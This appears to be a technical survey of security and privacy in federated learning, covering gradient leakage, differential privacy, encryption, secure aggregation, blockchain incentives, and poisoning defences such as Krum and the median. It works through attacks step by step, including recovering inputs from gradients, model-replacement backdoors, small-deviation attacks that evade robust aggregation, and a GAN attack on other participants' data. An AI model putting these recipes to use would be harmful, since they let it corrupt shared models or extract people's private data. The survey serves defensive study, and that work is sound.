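# Malicious participants and servers in federated learning, and blockchain incentives such as DeepChain

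## Federated learning and the honest-but-curious assumption, 2015–2017

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions holding it. A central server sends out the current model. Each participant, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains that model on its own records and sends back only the resulting change, called the update. The server combines the updates into an improved model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with the photos and typed text on people's phones in mind. Hospitals that are not allowed to pool patient records have a similar interest in the method.

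In federated learning, participants do not have to hand over their data, but they still depend on one another and on the server. The server has to combine the updates correctly, participants have to send updates they really computed, and nobody should be able to recover the underlying records from an update. The first privacy protocols, from 2015 to 2017, dealt mainly with this last risk. They assumed that everyone was honest but curious, meaning that they would follow the protocol and at worst read whatever messages they could see. Later research gradually dropped that assumption. One line of it, which includes the 2018 system DeepChain, uses blockchains to pay participants for good work and fine them for bad. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) found that most earlier surveys treated either privacy or security in isolation.

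### One training round

The symbol w denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and wₜ denotes their values at the start of round t. Participant k holds nₖ training examples, and n is the total across all participants. Fₖ(w) is the average loss, a measure of the model's error, on participant k's examples. A round runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them wₜ.
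2. Each of them computes an update from wₜ and its own data.
3. Each returns its update to the server, along with the number nₖ.
4. The server takes a weighted average and obtains wₜ₊₁.

In the simplest version, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, the update is a gradient: the list of slopes showing how the loss changes as each parameter changes. Participant k computes

gₖ = ∇Fₖ(wₜ)

and the server moves the model a small step against the average slope:

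wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The weighted average equals the gradient the server would have computed on the pooled data of the same participants, so a round of FedSGD is equivalent to one ordinary training step.

One step per round is slow when each round means a trip over a phone network. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, therefore has each participant take many steps before it reports. Starting from wₜ, it cuts its data into batches b of B examples, passes over them E times, and for every batch applies

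w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

where ℓ is the loss on that batch. It returns the model it ends up with, wₜ₊₁⁽ᵏ⁾, and the server averages the models themselves:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₜ₊₁⁽ᵏ⁾

A participant that makes five passes over 600 examples in batches of 10 takes 300 local steps per round. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, FedAvg with those settings trained a small image network to 99% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 20 rounds, while FedSGD needed 626. The gain was smaller when most participants held only two of the ten digits, with FedAvg taking 229 rounds and FedSGD 483. On a word-prediction task with posts from more than 500,000 authors, FedAvg took 35 rounds to reach an accuracy that FedSGD reached in 820.

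Both formulas assume that the participants and the server are honest. Each participant reports its own nₖ, and a participant that overstates it gains weight in the average. The server could also leave updates out or send different models to different participants. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that participants must place some trust in the server, and they treated corrupted updates as out of scope.

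### How an update can reveal data

An update never contains more information than the data it was computed from, and McMahan and colleagues expected it to contain much less. They also noted that if a model's inputs record which words appear in a text, the gradient is non-zero only for words that the user typed, so anyone who reads the update can list those words.

Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, drew attention to a more general leak, which needs only school calculus. Take the first layer of a neural network, y = Wx + b, where x is the input (say, the pixels of a photo), W a table of weights and b a list of biases. The i-th output is yᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, with wᵢ the i-th row of W. Let L be the loss on this one example. Raising bᵢ by a small amount raises yᵢ by exactly the same amount, so

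∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ

Raising one weight in the row changes yᵢ in proportion to the pixel which that weight multiplies, so

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) · x

The weight gradient is the input photo x multiplied by a single number, and the bias gradient is that number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore recovers x exactly, provided the bias gradient is not zero. For example, if x is (0.5, 0.8, 0.1) and the number is −0.4, the participant sends the weight gradient (−0.2, −0.32, −0.04) and the bias gradient −0.4. Dividing each component of the weight gradient by −0.4 gives x.

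FedAvg does not remove the problem. Enthoven and Al-Ars (2021), in *Fidel*, pointed out that the change in a weight is its gradient times the learning rate, which cancels in the division. If a participant takes several steps on the same single example, every step contributes a multiple of the same x, so dividing the totals still gives x.

Larger batches do blur the result. The participant then sends an average over B examples, and the division gives

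Σⱼ dⱼxⱼ / Σⱼ dⱼ

where dⱼ is the factor ∂L/∂yᵢ for example j. This is an overlay of all the photos in the batch, some faint and some strong. Two photos with equal factors come out as their midpoint, like a double exposure, and the quotient alone does not fix which two photos produced it.

Combining gradients across a batch does not always hide the individual examples, because many networks pass each output through a function named ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An example that gives a neuron a negative value contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch gives a positive value, the neuron's combined gradient comes from that example alone, and the division again recovers it exactly. This can happen at any neuron, so a layer with a thousand neurons has a thousand chances to reveal an example.

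In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) measured how much training data a server can recover from the updates it receives. They mainly studied a server that tampers with the model, but they first tested one that only reads updates, using a layer of 1,000 neurons with ordinary random weights. From batches of 100, this server recovered about 5% of MNIST digits and a little over 20% of ImageNet photos without error. For film reviews, the share fell from 90% in batches of 20 to 25% in batches of 100 and 13% in batches of 200. The leak persisted during training, with 23% of CIFAR-10 photos recovered at the start and 27% after 30 passes over the data.

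Enthoven and Al-Ars obtained about 20 of 30 MNIST digits from one update, using a layer of only 128 neurons. They counted a digit as revealed if it correlated with the original at 0.98 or more, while Boenisch and colleagues required a perfect copy, so the two results are not directly comparable. The figure is also their worst case, from a network that combined ReLU with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so isolates examples more often. In networks that begin with convolutional layers, which filter an image before the first fully connected layer, the division returns the filtered version, and Enthoven and Al-Ars had to train a second network to turn it back into a picture. The size of the leak therefore depends a good deal on the architecture, but batch size alone is a poor safeguard, especially as participants in federated learning often have little data.

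### Honest-but-curious, malicious and rational adversaries

A server that performs these divisions still follows the protocol, because it sends the right model and averages the updates correctly. Cryptographers call such a party honest-but-curious, or semi-honest. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, which under the definition in *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) includes changing, replaying or removing messages. Research on fault tolerance calls such a party Byzantine. Work on incentives adds the rational party, which departs from the protocol only when it benefits from doing so. Parties of any of these types may also collude, by pooling what they know or coordinating what they do.

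| Behaviour | A participant might | A server might |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious | keep every version of the shared model and compare them for traces of other people's data | divide weight gradients by bias gradients to recover training examples |
| Malicious | send a false update that makes the model misclassify certain images | report that an active participant has dropped out, in order to obtain its secrets |
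| Rational | send random numbers to collect a payment without the cost of training | skip some updates to save computation while charging for all of them |
| Colluding | subtract its own value and a partner's from a published sum to expose a third party | obtain keys from some participants and use them to read another's update |

These categories call for different remedies. Honest-but-curious behaviour leaves no trace in the messages, so fines cannot deter it and the protocol itself has to hide the data. A fine can deter a rational party if somebody can detect the offence and the fine exceeds the gain. A malicious party may be willing to lose money to do damage, so a deposit limits it only by making the attack more expensive.

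*Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) explains that a server colluding with all participants but one can subtract their contributions from the sum and read the one that remains. No protocol that publishes a sum can prevent this, so every secure summing scheme assumes some minimum number of honest participants.

Researchers continued to assume an honest-but-curious server after alternatives became available. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) describes the honest-but-curious adversary as a standard threat model, and also considers a malicious one that alters the model. In the encrypted design of *VFEFL* (2025), participants may lie and collude as long as at least two stay honest, but the server is assumed to follow the protocol.

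### Selective sharing and differential privacy

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (Shokri and Shmatikov, 2015) described a form of federated learning before the term was in use. Participants trained separately, each at its own pace, and uploaded only a chosen fraction of their gradients, usually the largest. A server added these to a shared set of parameters that every participant could download. On MNIST, sharing 10% of the gradients gave 99.14% accuracy and sharing 1% gave 98.71%, compared with 99.17% for a model trained on all the data in one place and 93.16% for a participant working alone.

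They explicitly assumed a passive adversary that follows the protocol, because they had in mind participants who were not actively malicious, such as medical institutions training an image-recognition model together. This assumption is reasonable for a few hospitals with contracts and reputations, but harder to defend for a million anonymous phones.

Sending fewer gradients also does less for privacy than it might seem, because each gradient that does arrive still carries its piece of the input, and several neurons can supply different pieces. Shokri and Shmatikov recognised that shared gradients could leak and added a second protection, differential privacy. This is a guarantee that the output of a computation hardly depends on any single record. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item, and any set of outputs O, a computation f must satisfy

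Pr[f(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ O]

The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely; at ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which gives little protection. The usual way to meet the condition is to limit how much one record can change the output, then add random noise in proportion to that limit divided by ε. Shokri and Shmatikov clipped every gradient to a fixed range, between −0.001 and 0.001 in their experiments, and added noise both when choosing which gradients to share and to the shared values.

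Accuracy fell as ε shrank, but with many participants who each shared a large fraction of their gradients, the noisy system still did better than training alone. Shokri and Shmatikov reported the privacy budget per uploaded parameter, so the total budget is the sum over all uploaded parameters. Their MNIST image network had 105,506 parameters. Uploading a tenth of them at a budget of 1 each gives a total of about 10,550 for every pass over the data, and a bound of e^10,550 provides no practical privacy guarantee.

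### Encrypted gradients

Phong and colleagues showed that an honest-but-curious server in this system could learn participants' data. They proposed replacing the noise with additively homomorphic encryption, which lets a party add encrypted numbers without the key. The participants encrypt their gradients, the server adds the encrypted values, and the participants decrypt the result. Since nobody adds noise, the model is as accurate as one trained without protection.

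The best-known scheme of this kind is Paillier encryption. Its public key is a number N, the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a whole number m, the sender picks a random r and computes

Enc(m) = (1 + N)ᵐ · rᴺ mod N²

where "mod N²" means the remainder after division by N². Multiplying two such ciphertexts adds the exponents of (1 + N), so

Enc(m₁) · Enc(m₂) mod N² is an encryption of m₁ + m₂.

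If three participants encrypt 3, 5 and 2, the server can multiply the ciphertexts and obtain an encryption of 10 without learning any of the numbers. Gradients are decimals, so participants first scale and round them to whole numbers. Phong and colleagues found the overhead tolerable, but the Google team that designed secure aggregation for phones considered that Paillier-based schemes required very heavy computation. It was planning for updates with millions of entries, sent by battery-powered devices.

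Encryption also requires trusting whoever holds the decryption key. If every participant has a copy, any one of them can expose all the others by passing it to the server. Threshold encryption avoids this by dividing the key into shares among n holders. Each holder uses its share to produce a partial decryption, and any t holders can combine their results to read the message, while fewer than t learn nothing. They can do this without assembling the complete key in one place. Honest holders can then agree to decrypt sums of updates but not individual ones, and a server that wants one participant's data needs the cooperation of t holders.

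The usual way to divide a secret is Shamir's secret sharing. For t = 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives one other point on the line. If the secret is 4 and the line is 4 + 3x, the holders at x = 1, 2 and 3 receive 7, 10 and 13. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point does not, because lines of every slope pass through it. Real schemes use modular arithmetic, with curves of higher degree when t is larger.

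### Secure aggregation

The server in FedSGD or FedAvg needs only the sum of the updates, each weighted by its number of examples, and the total number of examples. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues used this fact to design a protocol that hides each update behind random numbers, called masks, which cancel when the server adds the masked updates together. They gave the full version with security proofs in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017).

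Suppose participants A, B and C hold 3, 5 and 2. Each pair agrees on a secret mask: 10 for A and B, −4 for A and C, 7 for B and C. In each pair, the participant who comes first in the alphabet adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Participant | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 10 − 4 | 9 |
| B | 5 | − 10 + 7 | 2 |
| C | 2 | + 4 − 7 | −1 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 |

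The server receives 9, 2 and −1 and learns that the total is 10. With masks this small, it could still roughly guess the individual values, so the real protocol draws masks at random from 0 up to a limit R and does all sums modulo R, like hours on a clock. With R = 100, C's −1 becomes 99, and the total of 110 wraps round to 10. Every masked number is then equally likely whatever the original value, so the server learns only the sum.

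A real update has perhaps a million entries, and sending a mask of that length to every other participant would be far too slow. Each pair instead derives a short common secret by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard method that works even over a channel others can read. Both members then expand the secret into the same mask, a long string of pseudorandom numbers. With 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit entries, each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. This low overhead helps explain why the method has remained in use. *A Survey on Federated Analytics* (2024) calls pairwise masking the most lightweight technique for secure aggregation.

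The simple version fails when a phone loses its connection. If C disappears after the pairs have agreed on their masks, the server has only 9 + 2 = 11, which is the true sum of 8 plus the 3 left over from the two masks that C would have cancelled. To repair this, every participant distributes secret shares of its mask secrets beforehand, and the remaining participants send the server their shares of C's secrets so that it can remove the 3. But C's message may only be late. When −1 arrives, the server already knows C's masks and can compute C's private value as −1 − 4 + 7 = 2. This can happen by accident, even when the server is honest-but-curious.

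Bonawitz and colleagues had each participant add a personal mask on top of the pairwise masks and give the others shares of both the personal mask and the pairwise secrets. The server must declare whether each participant dropped out or stayed. The others then reveal their shares of the pairwise secrets for a participant that dropped out, or of the personal mask for one that stayed, but never both for the same participant. If a message arrives late from a participant already declared to have dropped out, the personal mask still hides it.

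The number of shares needed to recover a secret depends on how far the server is trusted. In the 2016 paper, shares from more than half of the participants are enough if the server is honest-but-curious. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server may lie about who dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of a limited number of participants. All three cases assume that the participants follow the protocol. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues presented a variant that protects privacy against an actively dishonest server, but it requires an extra round of messages and a registry of participants' identities.

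None of this protects the model's accuracy. If C enters 1,002 instead of 2, it sends 999, the total becomes 1,010, and the server cannot tell which participant is responsible. Stronger masking against a curious server makes a dishonest participant harder to catch, because the server cannot inspect individual updates. Participants can also collude with the server. If B and C reveal the masks they share with A, the server can compute A's value as 9 − 10 + 4 = 3.

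### Ledgers, smart contracts and zero-knowledge proofs

Masking and encryption also give participants no incentive to train properly. To provide one, designers have turned to ledgers, which are append-only records that many parties keep copies of. The most familiar kind is a blockchain, a sequence of blocks that each contain a short digital fingerprint of the previous block. If someone changes an old entry, its block no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. The parties follow an agreed procedure to choose each new block. A participant that does not trust the server can check the ledger to see which updates arrived and when.

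A smart contract is a program on a ledger that holds funds and releases them by fixed rules. It might take a deposit from each participant at the start of a round, return it to those who submit an update on time, and divide the remaining deposits among them. The contract can act only on what it can check from the ledger, such as a deadline, a signature or the result of a calculation, so it cannot verify that a participant trained on real photos. Everyone who keeps the ledger can read it, so an unencrypted gradient posted there would leak information about the training data to all of them instead of to one server.

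Updates on a public ledger therefore need encryption, but then the contract cannot read them. Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this problem by letting a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. A participant can prove that every entry of its encrypted update lies between −1 and 1, which would stop C from passing off 1,002 as an ordinary value. A key holder can also prove that it used the correct share in a partial decryption. In *VFEFL*, for example, participants attach proofs to their encrypted models and to their shares of the decryption key. A proof establishes only the chosen statement, so an update computed faithfully from wrongly labelled photos can pass a range check as easily as an honest one.

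## Participants who corrupt the shared model, from 2017

A server in federated learning does little more than add or average the participants' updates, and one false update can spoil the result. Attacks of this kind are called poisoning. In data poisoning, a participant trains as instructed but on false data, such as photos with the wrong labels. In model poisoning, it puts numbers of its own choosing directly into the update. Participants can also falsify updates to extract other people's data, but this section covers attacks on the model itself.

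Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average withstands even one malicious participant. Let n now be the number of participants (rather than of training examples), Vᵢ the update from participant i, and λᵢ its weight, which is not zero. The server computes Σᵢ λᵢVᵢ. If the last participant wants the result to be U, it sends

Vₙ = (U − Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ₙ₎ λᵢVᵢ) / λₙ

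and everyone else's contribution cancels. To hit U exactly, the attacker has to know the other updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assumed that it does. An attacker that only wants to stop the training needs no such knowledge, because one enormous update in almost any direction will do.

### Lost accuracy and backdoors

Untargeted attacks reduce the model's accuracy on its ordinary task. A large drop is easy to notice, but a small one may not be. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

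A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that the attacker has chosen. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*, define it with two functions: the correct one, m, and a hidden one, m*. The attacker wants a model that gives

m*(x) if x belongs to the trigger inputs, and m(x) otherwise.

Testing accuracy on ordinary data does not reveal a backdoor, since the model answers ordinary inputs correctly. The trigger can be a pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image, or something that already occurs in the world, in which case the attacker does not have to alter the input. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), by Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, gives the example of a car that reads a certain advertisement as a stop sign.

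### Model replacement

An honest majority would normally drown out one participant's backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got round this by scaling the malicious update up before sending it. Suppose the server starts from the model wₜ, receives a model w⁽ᵏ⁾ from each participant k in the round, and computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/γ) Σₖ (w⁽ᵏ⁾ − wₜ)

With plain averaging, γ is the number of participants in the round. A server that moves the model more cautiously uses a larger γ. The attacker wants wₜ₊₁ to equal its own backdoored model X. Putting X on the left and solving for the attacker's submission a gives

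a = wₜ + γ(X − wₜ) − Σ₍honest k₎ (w⁽ᵏ⁾ − wₜ)

The attacker cannot see the last term. Late in training, however, the honest participants make small changes in different directions, which nearly cancel, so the attacker can leave that term out:

a ≈ wₜ + γ(X − wₜ)

For example, ten participants train a model with a single parameter, and the server takes the plain average of the values they return. The current value is 1 and the attacker wants 2. Nine honest participants each return 1. The attacker sends 1 + 10 × (2 − 1) = 11, and the mean is (9 + 11)/10 = 2. If the honest values added up to 9.3 instead of 9, the mean would be 2.03, which is close enough for most purposes. An attacker who does not know the scaling factor γ, which is 10 here, can raise its guess from round to round and check whether the backdoor works.

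Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was image classification on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. The second was word prediction with 83,293 Reddit users, 100 per round, where the attacker wanted the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Immediately after a single round in which the server picked a single attacker, the backdoor worked almost every time, and accuracy on the main task did not suffer. The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued training. Backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly, while those planted near the end tended to last a long time.

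Attackers who control more participants can renew the backdoor. On the word task, controlling 0.01% of participants, or eight people, was enough to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Attackers who only poisoned their training data needed at least 50 times as many participants.

### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Robust aggregation replaces averaging with a rule that limits how far false updates can move the result. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding attackers can defeat one obvious candidate, which is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest participants send 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8, one attacker sends 99, and the other sends 20. The server picks 20 because it is the mean of all seven numbers, and the mean always has the smallest total squared distance to them.

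Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, ignores updates far from the others. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. If at most f of the n participants are malicious, the server proceeds as follows.

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others. This sum is the update's score.
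3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

The rule requires n > 2f + 2, which ensures that the n − f − 2 neighbours of any update include at least one honest update, since at most f can be malicious. A malicious update can then be chosen only if it lies reasonably close to honest ones. In the example, n = 7 and f = 2, so each score covers three neighbours. The honest value 3 has a score of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, while the attackers' 20 has a score of 144 + 225 + 256 = 625.

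Krum keeps one participant's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues sketched in the same paper, averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. Both rules compare every pair of updates, so the computation grows with the square of the number of participants.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for every parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes a fixed share β of the values at each end and averages the rest. β must be at least as large as the share of malicious participants, so the server needs an upper estimate of that share, which the median does not require. If both attackers in the example send 50, the rules compare as follows.

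| Rule | Result for 1, 3, 4, 5, 8, 50, 50 |
|---|---|
| Mean of the honest values only | 4.2 |
| Mean of all values | 17.3 |
| Krum, with f = 2 | 3 |
| Median | 5 |
| Trimmed mean, two values off each end | 5.7 |

Yin and colleagues split the MNIST digits among 40 machines and changed the labels on two of them, turning 0 into 9, 1 into 8 and so on. A simple classifier reached 88.0% accuracy without the attack. The attack lowered accuracy to 76.8% under averaging, but only to 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean.

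### Small deviations in many parameters

The median of the honest values in the table is 4, and the attackers shift it to 5. It would be 5 whether they sent 50 or 5 million. It would also be 5 if they sent 8, which would not look suspicious because an honest participant sent 8 too.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this observation. The attacker first trains honestly on the devices it controls and uses the results to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter across all participants. All its devices then send μ + zσ for each parameter, with z as large as the attacker can risk. Suppose it controls 24 of 50 participants. If two honest values lie beyond μ + zσ, they and the 24 false values form a majority of 26, and the false value is the median. Baruch and colleagues therefore set z to about 1.75, the value that 2/50, or 4%,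 of a normal distribution exceeds.

The same numbers can get past Krum. If d parameters vary independently among honest participants, each with standard deviation σ, the squared distance is about 2dσ² between two honest updates and about (1 + z²)dσ² between an honest update and the attacker's. When z is below 1, the false update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other, so Krum tends to select it.

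Baruch and colleagues tested this with 51 participants whose data all came from the same distribution. They also included Bulyan, a rule that selects candidates by applying Krum repeatedly, then takes their trimmed mean. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, where the small network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The middle column shows how much of that accuracy the model lost. The last column is for an attack that planted a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image.

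| Rule | Accuracy lost (20% malicious, z = 1) | Images with the square misclassified (24% malicious, z = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging did best in both tests because it dilutes a small malicious change with all the honest updates. But returning to averaging would make the server vulnerable to model replacement again. Baruch and colleagues also note that an attacker can use one device to attack averaging and the others to attack the filters.

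Later attackers adapt the deviation to the server's rule, and Shejwalkar and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. Fang and colleagues (2020) average the honest updates available to the attacker, move every parameter in the direction opposite to its sign in that average, and search for a step that still passes the rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in an earlier paper of their own, also fit the direction to the dataset and look for the largest step that passes, which makes the attack much stronger.

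A large number of parameters helps the attacker. If each of a million parameters shifts by an amount too small to notice, the model as a whole moves 1,000 times that distance. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters, assuming only a limit on how widely honest updates vary in any direction. The best possible rules avoid that growth.

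### Honest participants with unusual data

Krum's guarantee assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, but federated learning exists largely because participants' data differ. A clinic that treats a rare disease, or a teenager who writes in slang, will send updates far from everyone else's. García-Márquez and colleagues acknowledge that such participants can be hard to distinguish from attackers, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that attackers can hide their own updates among the skewed ones.

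A server that filters strictly therefore loses accuracy even when nobody attacks. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task, accuracy was 19.3% with averaging and 16.2% with a median-based rule. In a CIFAR-10 test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, with 1,000 participants whose data differed, averaging reached 86.6%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, which suggests that much of Krum's loss comes from relying on a single participant.

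Differences between participants' data also help the attacker directly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated a round with 1,000 participants and found their updates widely scattered around the current model. A malicious update close to the current model lies where the updates are densest, so Krum selects it with high probability even if the attacker controls a tiny fraction of the participants. The attacker does not have to scale the update, because Krum does not average updates.

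Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, put a number on how the honest participants' diversity limits any rule. They define a robustness coefficient κ* as the worst case, over all possible updates and all choices of n − f honest participants, of

(squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average) / (average squared distance of honest updates from their own average)

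A smaller κ* is better, but no rule can get below f/(n − 2f) when f of the n participants are malicious. For 100 participants of whom ten are malicious, that minimum is 0.125. Their formulas put κ* in this case between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it averages the 90 best-scoring updates. This was the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum. If the honest updates spread twice as widely, the same κ* allows an attacker to move the result twice as far.

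Filters will sometimes flag honest participants, so their designers can try to reduce the harm this does. *FedSurrogate* (2026) proposes a defence against backdoors that keeps suspected participants in the average. The server looks for the layers where the malicious signal concentrates. It replaces only those layers of a suspect's model with the corresponding layers from the most similar trusted participant, and keeps the rest.

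### How many devices an attacker can control

Most studies of untargeted attacks and defences against them used 50 to 100 participants, 20% to 50% of them malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that such shares are unrealistic for the systems that companies run. Google uses federated learning to train its phone keyboard, Gboard, which has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. The attacker would have to buy devices at about $25 each and break their protections, rent a large network of hacked phones, or hijack a popular app. It would then have to keep its code working as the training task changed. Anyone with such access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

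They put the realistic limit on compromised participants at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires control over the phone's software. For Gboard, that would still be a million phones for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning.

To see what such attackers could do, they simulated a federation of 34,000 participants who trained on handwritten characters, with 50 in each round, and smaller federations for CIFAR-10 and shopping records. Within the limits, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point if the server used Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or even norm bounding. In norm bounding, a very simple defence, the server sets a maximum length τ and multiplies any longer update V by τ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is its length. This takes hardly more computation than averaging. In a separate run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants sending poisoned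 models, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean remained completely robust, and norm bounding lost less than five percentage points of accuracy.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also claimed that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but their evidence for this is weaker. The claim matters because plain averaging was the only rule that companies had deployed at the time. For model poisoning by 0.01% of participants on the character task, they report a fall in accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% in their introduction, but a loss of about two points in their results section. They also judge each attack by the best accuracy that the model reached in any round. With 50 participants per round, an attacker holding 0.01% of the federation is selected about once in 200 rounds, and under plain averaging a single enormous update ends all further learning. Over 500 rounds, the chance that the attacker is selected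 at least once is about 92%. The final model would then probably be useless, although a server that stores and tests its earlier models could go back to the best one.

Federations of banks or hospitals have at most about 100 members, so one dishonest member can be a large share of the total, such as 10% in a group of ten hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning unlikely in this setting because the members have contracts with one another and professional staff look after their systems, so an attacker would have to break into an institution and remain unnoticed. Their simulations for this setting tested only false data from the institutions' customers, which did no harm. They also assume that the operator prevents Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many participants, so their conclusions do not apply to networks that anyone can join.

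Their experiments did not include backdoors, which may need only a few malicious participants. The eight Reddit users in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment made up 0.01% of all participants, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues regard as realistic for model poisoning, but the server used plain averaging. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues limited the length of updates and added random noise, the attacker needed about 5% of the participants in a round, or 50 out of 1,000, to keep its backdoor effective. An attacker with 0.01% of a large federation would have, on average, one participant in every ten rounds of that size. A length limit therefore probably offers good protection against a sudden backdoor too, although a limit and noise level strict enough to stop the attack also lowered the model's accuracy.

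This test measured the backdoor after a single round, but an attacker could add a little each round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats this slower method as the realistic threat, with several malicious participants submitting backdoored updates over many rounds. It describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice. It also notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as the others keep training, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed.

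Recent research has not settled how much protection a deployed system needs. The case for simple defences is strong for untargeted attacks on large, well-guarded phone networks, but much less certain for slow backdoors and small federations. Researchers do not always test new defences against the most demanding attacks. García-Márquez and colleagues, for example, tested their combination of Krum and a blockchain against participants who scramble labels or plant a pixel pattern, but not against the small coordinated shifts that defeated Krum in 2019.

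Percentages may also be the wrong measure. Bareilles and colleagues cite 2025 research in which a nearly constant number of poisoned samples was enough to corrupt large language models. If backdoors in federated learning worked similarly, an attacker would need a roughly fixed number of devices rather than a certain share, and a bigger federation would be less safe than a limit of 0.01% implies. The result may not carry over, because averaging dilutes each participant's update as the federation grows.

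## Participants who falsify updates to extract others' data, from 2017

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the server, but all participants receive the new shared model after every round. A participant that subtracts the old model and its own contribution from the new one learns the combined update of everyone else. By falsifying its own update, it can also alter the shared model so that the others' next updates reveal more about their data. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) used this idea in *Deep Models Under the GAN* to imitate images that only another participant held.

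### The GAN attack

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator scores how closely each image resembles real ones. The generator adjusts its output to raise the score without receiving any real images. Hitaj and colleagues compare the generator to a police artist who has never seen the suspect and improves a sketch using a witness's comments.

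In federated learning, the attacker can use the shared model as the discriminator, because the other participants have trained it to recognise their images. Suppose the victim holds handwritten 3s and 1s, and the attacker holds only 1s. The participants have agreed on the model's structure and labels, so the attacker knows the label for the 3s but not what they look like. Once the model is reasonably accurate, the following steps repeat.

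1. The victim trains the model on its 3s and 1s and uploads its update.
2. The attacker downloads the new model and trains a generator to produce images that the model classifies under the victim's label.
3. The attacker gives these images a different label, which it has reserved for itself.
4. It trains its own copy of the model on its 1s and the mislabelled images, and uploads the result.

The false update in step 4 trains the shared model to put images resembling 3s under the wrong label. When the victim trains again, its real 3s counteract this, and the model has to learn finer details to distinguish them from the imitations. The generator can then learn those details too.

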